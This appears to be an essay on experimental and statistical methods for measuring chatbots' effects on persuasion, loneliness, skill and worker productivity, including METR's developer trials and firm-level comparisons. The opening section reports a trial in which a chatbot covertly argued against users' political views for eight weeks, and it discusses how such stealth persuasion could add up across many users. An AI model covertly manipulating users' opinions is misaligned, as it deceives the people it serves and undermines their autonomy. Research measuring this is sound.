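Warning participants would spoil an experiment on covert persuasion, because people who expect a chatbot to argue with them will notice when it does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

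The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert arguments may have been weak, or users may rarely have seen them. The 1-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it includes people who never mentioned the policy. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot affected nobody else, the effect on those users would be 0.034 ÷ 0.1, or 0.34 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of the open conversation. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a chatbot that raises the topic itself.

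Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. They are right that exposure matters as much as persuasive power, but exposure can also favour covert persuasion. A chatbot that covertly shifts all its users by 1 point has the same total effect as an open conversation that shifts people by 21 points but reaches only one user in 21.

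Ordinary political conversation with a chatbot seems to have little effect on people's opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side shifted opinions, but a model that discussed the issue without such an instruction had no detectable effect. The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them.

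Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AI can persuade people who do take part in an open conversation. Their four experiments covered 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. A campaign would therefore gain about 13 points by using AI where there would have been no persuasion, and 4.6 points by using it to replace very good human persuaders.

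The researchers also randomly assigned some conversations to a version of the AI limited to the speed and message length of a human debater. With this limit, the number of factual claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The amount of information therefore seems to explain most of the advantage, and limiting message length might protect users.

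Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, found that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured behaviour directly, by letting participants give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 21 pence relative to the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

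Most of the effect on opinion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, an effect that chance could explain. After about four and a half months, the groups no longer differed detectably in their willingness to make a new donation.

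These follow-ups cover conversations within one short study. It is still unknown whether open persuasion builds up when people talk to the same chatbot every day, because participants in the eight-week trial had only one open conversation.

### Wellbeing: when users choose the dose

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of chatbots and loneliness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. The groups differed in whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and in whether they chose their own topics or received a personal or non-personal prompt each day.

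Every group used a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and people also spent less time with others, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. (Kuta and colleagues' three-week trial of therapy chatbots did include people without a chatbot, but it was small and measured other outcomes, chiefly depression.)

The differences between the groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice finished 0.04 points lower than people who used text, and people who used the engaging voice finished 0.03 points lower. On a 1 to 5 scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot, the two voice groups finished 0.07 and 0.11 points lower than the text group, respectively. People given personal prompts finished 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

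Even these comparisons are not fully experimental, because the researchers adjusted them for minutes of use, which the voices had changed. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Adjusting for minutes therefore compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text, which partly undoes the randomisation. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so adjusting for that measure could hide any effect that appeared in that week.

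People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and were more dependent on it. The trial randomly assigned only the format and topic of the conversations, and participants chose how long to talk. The comparison by time spent is therefore observational, like one from a survey, and doesn't establish that chatting made them lonely.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. This accounts for people who were already lonely when they enrolled and then chatted a lot, but not for people who became lonely during the study for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose 100 participants all start at 2.2 on the loneliness scale, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them. In the second week, 20 of them go through a break-up. Their loneliness rises to 3.0, and many turn to the chatbot for company.

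| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People with a break-up (loneliness 3.0) | 15 | 5 |
| Everyone else (loneliness 2.2) | 15 | 65 |
| Average loneliness at the end | 2.60 | 2.26 |

Heavy users end up 0.34 points lonelier even though the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for initial loneliness does not remove this difference, because everyone started at the same level.

Fang and colleagues accurately write in their abstract that heavy use "correlated with" loneliness. But they titled the relevant section "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness", a causal claim that their design cannot establish.

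To find out whether more use causes loneliness, researchers would have to vary at random how much people use the chatbot. They could assign daily limits of 5, 15 or 30 minutes, or choose who receives reminders to take a break, as in the encouragement designs of the previous section. The voices cannot serve as such an encouragement. They lengthened use by one to two minutes a day, but they also changed what the chatbot said and how it sounded, so any difference in loneliness could come from the longer use or from those changes.

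The trial also included little heavy use. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot. So the results are weak evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

### Skill: taking the tool away

A worker's output with AI combines the skill of the worker and the power of the tool. To measure learning, researchers have to take the tool away and compare

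effect on skill = average unaided score after practice with AI − average unaided score after practice without AI

A negative result need not mean that anyone got worse. Both groups may have improved, with the group that practised alone improving more.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a trial with 986 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never written code. One group got access to ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The other learned to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant then worked on two 90-minute data-science tasks. Scores were set on a scale based on the performance of professional data scientists. The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher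 on prediction.

When both groups later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better than the comparison group. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone wears it. The result does not show that ChatGPT eroded anyone's skill, and three hours is very little time to learn data science. The ChatGPT group was, however, worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

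Other short trials found more favourable results. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomised AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. Access raised performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points, and the apprentices understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards. In an experiment by Germán Reyes and co-authors, students with AI access learned more, and the gain persisted a week later when they worked alone. The essays they then wrote without AI were also better in style and relevance, and this improvement was larger among students who had used the AI to explain ideas than among those who had used it to write text. However, the students chose how to use the AI, so that difference may reflect other differences between the two groups.

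Randomly assigning how people use an AI system solves this problem. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment on mathematics in a Turkish high school. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but then did worse on an exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this loss. Because the experiment assigned the versions at random, the difference in exam results is due to the tutor's design rather than to differences between the students.

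An exam soon after practice doesn't measure how a professional's skill changes over months of work. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. They randomly assigned 90 lawyers to receive an AI drafting tool from Google, while the other 43 kept their usual methods and received the tool after the trial. Independent lawyers graded the work without knowing which group it came from. Drafts written with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90.

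At the end, everyone corrected a badly flawed patent draft without AI. Lawyers who had been using the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to the newsletter The Signal, so three months of AI use did not erode skill on average. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, written by two of the researchers for Google Research, reports that the benefit went to senior lawyers. Juniors, those with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, but more of them scored well and more scored badly. Autor told Fortune that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

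That warning may be wise, but the trial offers little support for it. Park (2026), in the Korean-language account *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, notes that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 7 of them from the comparison group. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is then roughly

√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

The true effect could therefore lie about 0.9 standard deviations above or below the estimate. An average near zero is compatible with juniors gaining as much as the seniors' 0.45, or losing as much. Seven people are also too few to show how much scores vary without AI. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants. Google funded the work, and the firms already did patent work for the company, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but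 lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

Evidence that experts lose skills they already had comes from a weaker design, a before–after comparison. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, who began using AI to spot precancerous growths. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days without the tool, they found growths significantly less often. A change in patients or workload could have contributed to the drop. A trial could randomise which doctors get the tool for three months, then withdraw it from all of them and compare how many growths each group finds.

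### How long a trial should last

Short trials can overstate or understate a system's effects on users. People may enjoy a new chatbot for a month and then get bored, or they may start to confide in it only after six months. Short trials can also miss a loss of skill. A junior lawyer who uses AI to skip the tedious part of learning to draft may not notice the loss until years later, when a client relies on their judgment.

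Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot causes a severe crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 participants, the size of the loneliness study, would have about a 9% chance of including at least one such case, yet there would be 10,000 cases among 100 million users. If one person in 10,000 would have such a crisis without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubles that rate, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the difference, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section. Trials are even less likely to include these cases because researchers exclude the most vulnerable people to protect them. Trials of this kind therefore cannot settle whether chatbots contributed to the suicides over which families have sued. The section on incident reports discusses those cases.

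Participants drop out of longer trials. Of the 133 patent lawyers, 42 did not complete the unaided test. The two groups lost similar shares, 31% with the tool and 33% without it, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that the same kinds of people left each group. In a hypothetical year-long trial of a companion chatbot, each group starts with 100 people and loses 30. Among the 70 who remain in each group, 14 are severely lonely, so the chatbot appears to make no difference. If all the dropouts from the chatbot group were severely lonely and none of those from the other group were, the true figures would be 44 and 14 out of 100. The reverse is equally possible, so without further assumptions the data allow any effect from 30 percentage points of harm to 30 points of benefit.

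The comparison group also starts to use AI on its own. If using AI raises a score by 10 points for everyone who uses it, then

measured difference = 10 × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the comparison group)

Suppose using AI improves an outcome by 10 points. If 95% of the treatment group and 5% of the comparison group use it in the first month, the groups differ by 9 points. If the comparison group's share rises to 55% by the end of the year, the difference falls to 4 points, and the benefit appears to fade even though the effect of using AI is the same. Measured harms shrink in the same way. Researchers can ask participants about outside use or record it on devices they supply, but they can hardly forbid adults to use a free chatbot for a year.

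The tool may change as well. Google updated the patent lawyers' software several times during the study, including the model behind it, so the three-month result covers several versions of the software.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the exposure short and the follow-up long. Participants had to complete only a few conversations and one later survey, which about 69% of those in the opinion experiments answered. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or to a human. This design suits effects that begin with a single conversation and may fade, but it cannot measure effects that take a year of daily use to develop.

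## Experiments on productivity at work

Productivity is easier to study than loneliness or political opinion because many tasks at work take only hours. Trials can therefore be short, and researchers can observe the same person with and without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial of this kind with programmers in early 2025 and repeated it later that year. By February 2026 it had judged the second set of results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

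### Early 2025: a coin flip for every task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI on those tasks, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it.

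Randomising tasks put each programmer in both conditions, so differences in speed between programmers could not distort the result. The same method would have worked badly in Penda's clinics, because an officer who sees a warning about one patient remembers it when treating the next. A programmer who fixes one bug with AI probably learns less that would speed up an unrelated task.

The programmers also had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. The 2025 trial shows the danger. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that the 10 programmers who finished tasks of both kinds wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. (The section on usage logs covers estimates from code volume.)

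The researchers estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 tasks, programmers took an estimated 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

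The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%, which was wrong by about 39 minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers could judge fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). The researchers calculated the slowdown from the working times that the programmers themselves reported for each task.

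Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think that the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, and the size of those projects, limited how much the AI could help. This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on comparisons within a sample of 16 people, and the researchers call those comparisons speculative.

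The trial was also too small to reveal much about other programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that effects differ between studies of AI as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find that programmers using the same AI took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The probability that AI slowed programmers down on average would be between 66% and 79%.

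The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of AI in late 2026, because models have since become much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. These figures measure capability and cannot replace a new trial of programmers.

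### Late 2025: the comparison group disappears

METR began such a trial in August 2025. It kept the coin flip for every task but included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not trust its results.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
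|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the new results suggest that AI had begun to save time, although both intervals include no change. But by then many programmers were using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and more of them declined to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

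Among the programmers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. A programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on each of six ordinary tasks. The other four suit AI well and take 40 minutes each with it. The programmer submits the six ordinary tasks and one of the four that suit AI, and does the other three outside the trial.

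| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 600 | 570 | −5% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 400 | 160 | −60% |
| All ten tasks | 1,000 | 730 | −27% |
| The seven submitted tasks | 700 | 610 | −13% |

AI reduces the time this programmer's tasks take by 27%, but the trial's estimate would be 13%. Recruiting a thousand more programmers who behave in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate at about 13%. If half of the programmers withheld tasks in this way and the other half submitted all of theirs, the estimated saving would be 1 − (730 + 610) ÷ (1,000 + 700), or 21%.

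In this example, the coin flip still gives a fair answer about the seven submitted tasks, but not about all ten. The results are distorted more when programmers abandon tasks after the coin flip. Some programmers in the trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining tasks done without AI are unusually short, which makes AI look slower than it is.

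Agents also made it hard to record the time spent on a task. Suppose an agent works on a task for an hour while the programmer gives it 15 minutes of attention and spends the other 45 on something else. If the task would have taken 100 minutes by hand, the time saved is 40% or 85%, depending on whether the programmer records 60 minutes or 15.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that programmers were likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data could hardly show how much faster. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the tasks and programmers missing from the data. TFD found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain most. It estimated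 an overall saving of about 20%, assuming that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled these favourable cases.

TFD calls this a rough heuristic and uses values chosen to favour AI. Even so, 20% isn't an upper limit. The programmer who avoided submitting 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two hours was describing a 90% saving, far above anything TFD could observe in the tasks that people submitted. The trial could no longer test whether such claims are true.

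### Replacing the design

Higher pay might bring some people back, so METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments. But the cost grows as AI improves. At $50 an hour, paying someone to do a task costs $100 if it takes two hours with AI and $1,000 if it takes 20 hours without it.

Researchers can instead use an older design in which they choose the task themselves, so participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. Because everyone does the same task, researchers can also check all the work with the same tests. However, this design is less realistic. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most programming work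 and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data, which makes the AI look more useful than it would on typical work. People can also still decline to take part.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes dropping the group without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each of about 50 tasks would take an unaided person and measure only how long it takes with AI. For example, they might estimate that building a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript would take 80 hours unaided. If tasks took an average of one hour with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. The design is cheap and nobody has to give up AI, but the unaided times are guesses. If the interpreter would have taken 40 hours, the study would overstate the gain twofold, and more data from people with AI would not reveal the mistake.

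Researchers can also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant has AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have no reason to sort their tasks by how well AI can do them. However, METR expects more refusals with this design, because people in the comparison group have to give up AI completely. The estimate is also less precise, since people differ in more ways than one person's tasks do.

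Anthropic's economists avoided the refusals by giving coding agents to social scientists who did not yet use them, instead of taking AI away from people who already used it. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the trial, which began in March 2026. Anthropic gave 400 of the social scientists, chosen at random, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the researchers may still publish work from the extra projects, or they may abandon them.

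Researchers in the comparison group could also use AI, and many did. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, versus 35% in the comparison group. The gaps for cleaning data and checking results were 9 and 11 percentage points. For these extra users alone to explain the 14% rise in projects, they would have had to start 2.3 to 3 times as many projects as they otherwise would have. More likely, some researchers who already used a chatbot switched to the agent and did more with it, or chance contributed to the rise.

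This design will also become harder to repeat. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October 2026, so there are fewer and fewer non-users to recruit. Those who remain may gain less from AI than early adopters did, or they may just not have tried it. Anthropic also sells the product it tested, but its commercial interest is unlikely to explain a finding of no increase in papers.

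If nobody will work without AI, the last option is to compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

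The pilot solves several of the earlier problems. All participants have a capable AI, they cannot choose the task, and the eight hours count only active human work, so it matters less what they do while an agent is running. But the pilot does not measure how either model compares with no AI. If a different trial found that Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working by hand, researchers could multiply 2 by 1.8 to estimate that Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast, but only if both trials used similar people and tasks.

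A ratio of times can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 52 in their first 4.4 hours, then need the rest of the day to reach 50. People with the newer model reach 50 after 4.4 hours. They are 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but at that point their script runs only two minutes faster. Researchers therefore need to report progress over the whole day, and repeat the comparison on many tasks, before they can say how much a new model speeds up research.

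### Faster work and more valuable work

All of these designs measure speed or the amount of work done, but an employer cares about what the work is worth. The two differ because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four program changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a program change but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two and now produces four documents and eight changes.

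METR assumes for illustration that the value of a day's work is √(documents × changes), so each extra change adds less value unless the number of documents also grows. Under this assumption, the question "how much does AI help?" has three different answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours by hand ÷ 6 hours with AI | 1.33 times |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 1.41 times |
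| Speed on the new tasks | 12 hours by hand ÷ 8 hours with AI | 1.5 times |

The speed-up on the old tasks understates the gain in value because it doesn't count the engineer's freedom to do more of the work that AI speeds up. The speed-up on the new tasks is too high a measure, since the engineer would never have spent 12 hours on that mixture of tasks without AI. In METR's other example, AI makes program changes five times as fast. The speed-up is then 1.67 times on the old tasks and 3 times on the new ones, and the gain in value is 2.24 times.

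The gap can be much larger. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The speed-up over the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, even if the website hardly matters. METR's staff call such work a "Cadillac task", something people do only because AI has made it quick.

METR's ordering, which places value between the two speeds, holds only if people know how much AI helps them on each task and divide their time accordingly. The 16 programmers studied in early 2025 did not know how much it helped them. Someone who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task may do more of that task and produce less value than before.

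In the spring of 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI affected the speed of their work and, separately, its value (*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, 2026). The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. The median answer for value was that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

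Respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, as METR had predicted, which suggests that they understood the difference. The size of the reported gains is harder to believe. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Two versions of the value question should have produced matching answers but did not. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

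METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for a common tendency to overestimate their gains, or overcorrected for it.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The 16 programmers expected almost the same increase in speed at the time, but the trial measured a slowdown. They had predicted a 24% cut in time, which means working 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3, times as fast. The survey respondents were different people with different work, so their estimate could be right, but the similarity is a reason to suspect that they were also too optimistic.

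After the trial, the programmers believed that they had worked 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), but the measured figure was 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), about two-thirds of what they believed. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same proportion, their speed-up would be 2 times instead of 3, and their gain in value would be between 0.94 and 1.34 times instead of 1.4 and 2. This calculation is rough, and nobody knows whether the error is still that large. It may be smaller, because people have more experience with AI now and a big saving is easier to notice than a small one. Still, the survey is better evidence that technical workers feel much more productive than of how much more they produce.

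METR suggests improving such surveys by asking managers, who see the work of many people, and by asking the same respondents again over time. It would also like to ask people how much money they would want in return for losing AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, and researchers would again have a small group of people working without AI. In the 2026 survey the question was hypothetical, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI.

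### A colleague as the comparison

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on how AI affects performance, the sharing of expertise and the social side of teamwork. It took place at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024, when employees there were still willing to go without AI for a day. Employees worked on product-development problems from their own business. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair with a specialist from another department, and to work with or without AI.

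METR's early trials could only compare a programmer with AI to the same programmer without it. With four groups, the researchers at Procter & Gamble could also compare AI with a human colleague. Employees who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. For a manager who decides how to staff a project, this is a more useful comparison than AI against nothing. The design also shows whether AI adds less when people already have a colleague:

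difference = (pairs with AI − pairs without AI) − (individuals with AI − individuals without AI)

A negative result would mean that AI and a colleague partly replace each other.

METR's trials of programmers mainly measured time, although Becker and colleagues also compared the code in the first trial and found it was of similar quality with and without AI. The experiment at Procter & Gamble focused on the quality of proposals, which is still a process measure, because evaluators rated them before anyone had made or sold the products. A one-day exercise also favors AI as a teammate, because it leaves out much of what colleagues do for each other over months, such as remembering why an earlier idea failed or persuading another department to cooperate. To find out whether a company that replaced pairs with individuals using AI would develop better products, researchers would need to study the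 output of whole firms, usually without random assignment.

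## Comparisons from firm, labour and research records

Managers usually buy AI tools because they expect a benefit, so firms that have the tools differ from firms that don't. Researchers who study whole firms therefore have to find a comparison in existing records, such as payrolls, logs of programmers' work and lists of published papers. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among those who have not adopted.

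Suppose a group of firms completes an average of 100 projects each in the year before adopting an AI tool and 130 in the year after. Over the same period, firms without the tool go from 100 to 115. Something else, such as a growing economy, must have raised output at the firms without the tool, and it presumably helped the adopters too. The estimated effect of the tool is

(130 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 15 projects

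The adopters' counterfactual is then 115 projects. This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without AI the adopters' average would have changed by the same amount as the others'. If the assumption is false, the error goes straight into the result:

estimate = effect on adopters + (adopters' change without AI − others' change without AI)

Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't can start at different levels, but researchers then have to decide whether the two groups' trends would have been parallel in amounts or in percentages without AI. For example, adopters might go from 200 to 250 projects per firm while the others go from 100 to 115. AI then added 35 projects per adopter if adopters would otherwise have gained 15, but only 20 if they would have gained 15%, or 30 projects.

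### When the trends are not parallel

Fast-growing firms may adopt AI early because they have money to spend. In the first example, suppose the adopters had gained 25 projects in the year before adoption, and the others 15. At that rate the adopters would have reached 125 without AI, so the tool added 5 projects rather than 15. Researchers look for this problem by comparing the groups' trends before adoption. Similar trends make the comparison more credible, but a firm may still have bought AI because it had just won a large contract, which would have raised its output that year anyway.

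A less obvious error can arise when firms adopt AI at different times (staggered adoption). In a simple example, two firms would each have stayed at 100 projects a year without AI, and the benefit of AI grows as their staff learn to use it.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm (adopts in year 1) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late firm (adopts in year 2) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Only the late firm adopts AI between years 1 and 2, so a standard regression partly uses the early firm as the comparison. That comparison gives (110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10, which makes AI look harmful although it helped both firms. Newer methods compare each adopter only with firms that have not adopted yet, but such firms become scarce as AI spreads.

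Researchers also need to know when adoption happened, because a wrong date can make a benefit appear where none exists. One team estimated that scientists post more papers after they start writing with large language models. It dated adoption to the first month in which software flagged one of a scientist's abstracts as AI-written. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this rule selects unproductive months for the period before adoption.

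For example, suppose scientists post half a paper a month on average, and a detector flags 20% of abstracts at random. Before a scientist's first flag, only unflagged papers can appear, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 papers a month. Afterwards, the average is 0.5. Output seems to rise by 25% even though AI had no effect on it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, reply that the mechanism is possible but does not prove that the true effect is zero. They tested a random flag that fired as often as the real detector, and it produced a substantially smaller association than the one they had measured. So the dating rule probably does not explain the whole gain. But scientists may turn to a language model just when they have several papers to write up, and this test cannot rule that out.

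### More code, but not much more software

The largest study of AI inside firms avoids the dating problem by using records of when each firm adopted AI tools. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, and estimated the effects of coding assistants, which suggest code as people work, separately from those of agents.

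| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | no significant rise | no significant rise; the data rule out more than 12% |

Only the increase in commits was statistically significant for assistants, while all three increases in coding were significant for agents. A task counted as finished once the code was in use, so the last row measures something closer to what a firm wants from its programmers. Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the tasks should have taken, which suggests that firms were not hiding a gain by defining larger tasks.

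The likely explanation is code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes live. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If programmers submit 123 changes a week instead of 100 but their colleagues can check only 105, the firm finishes 5% more work and a queue of unreviewed changes builds up.

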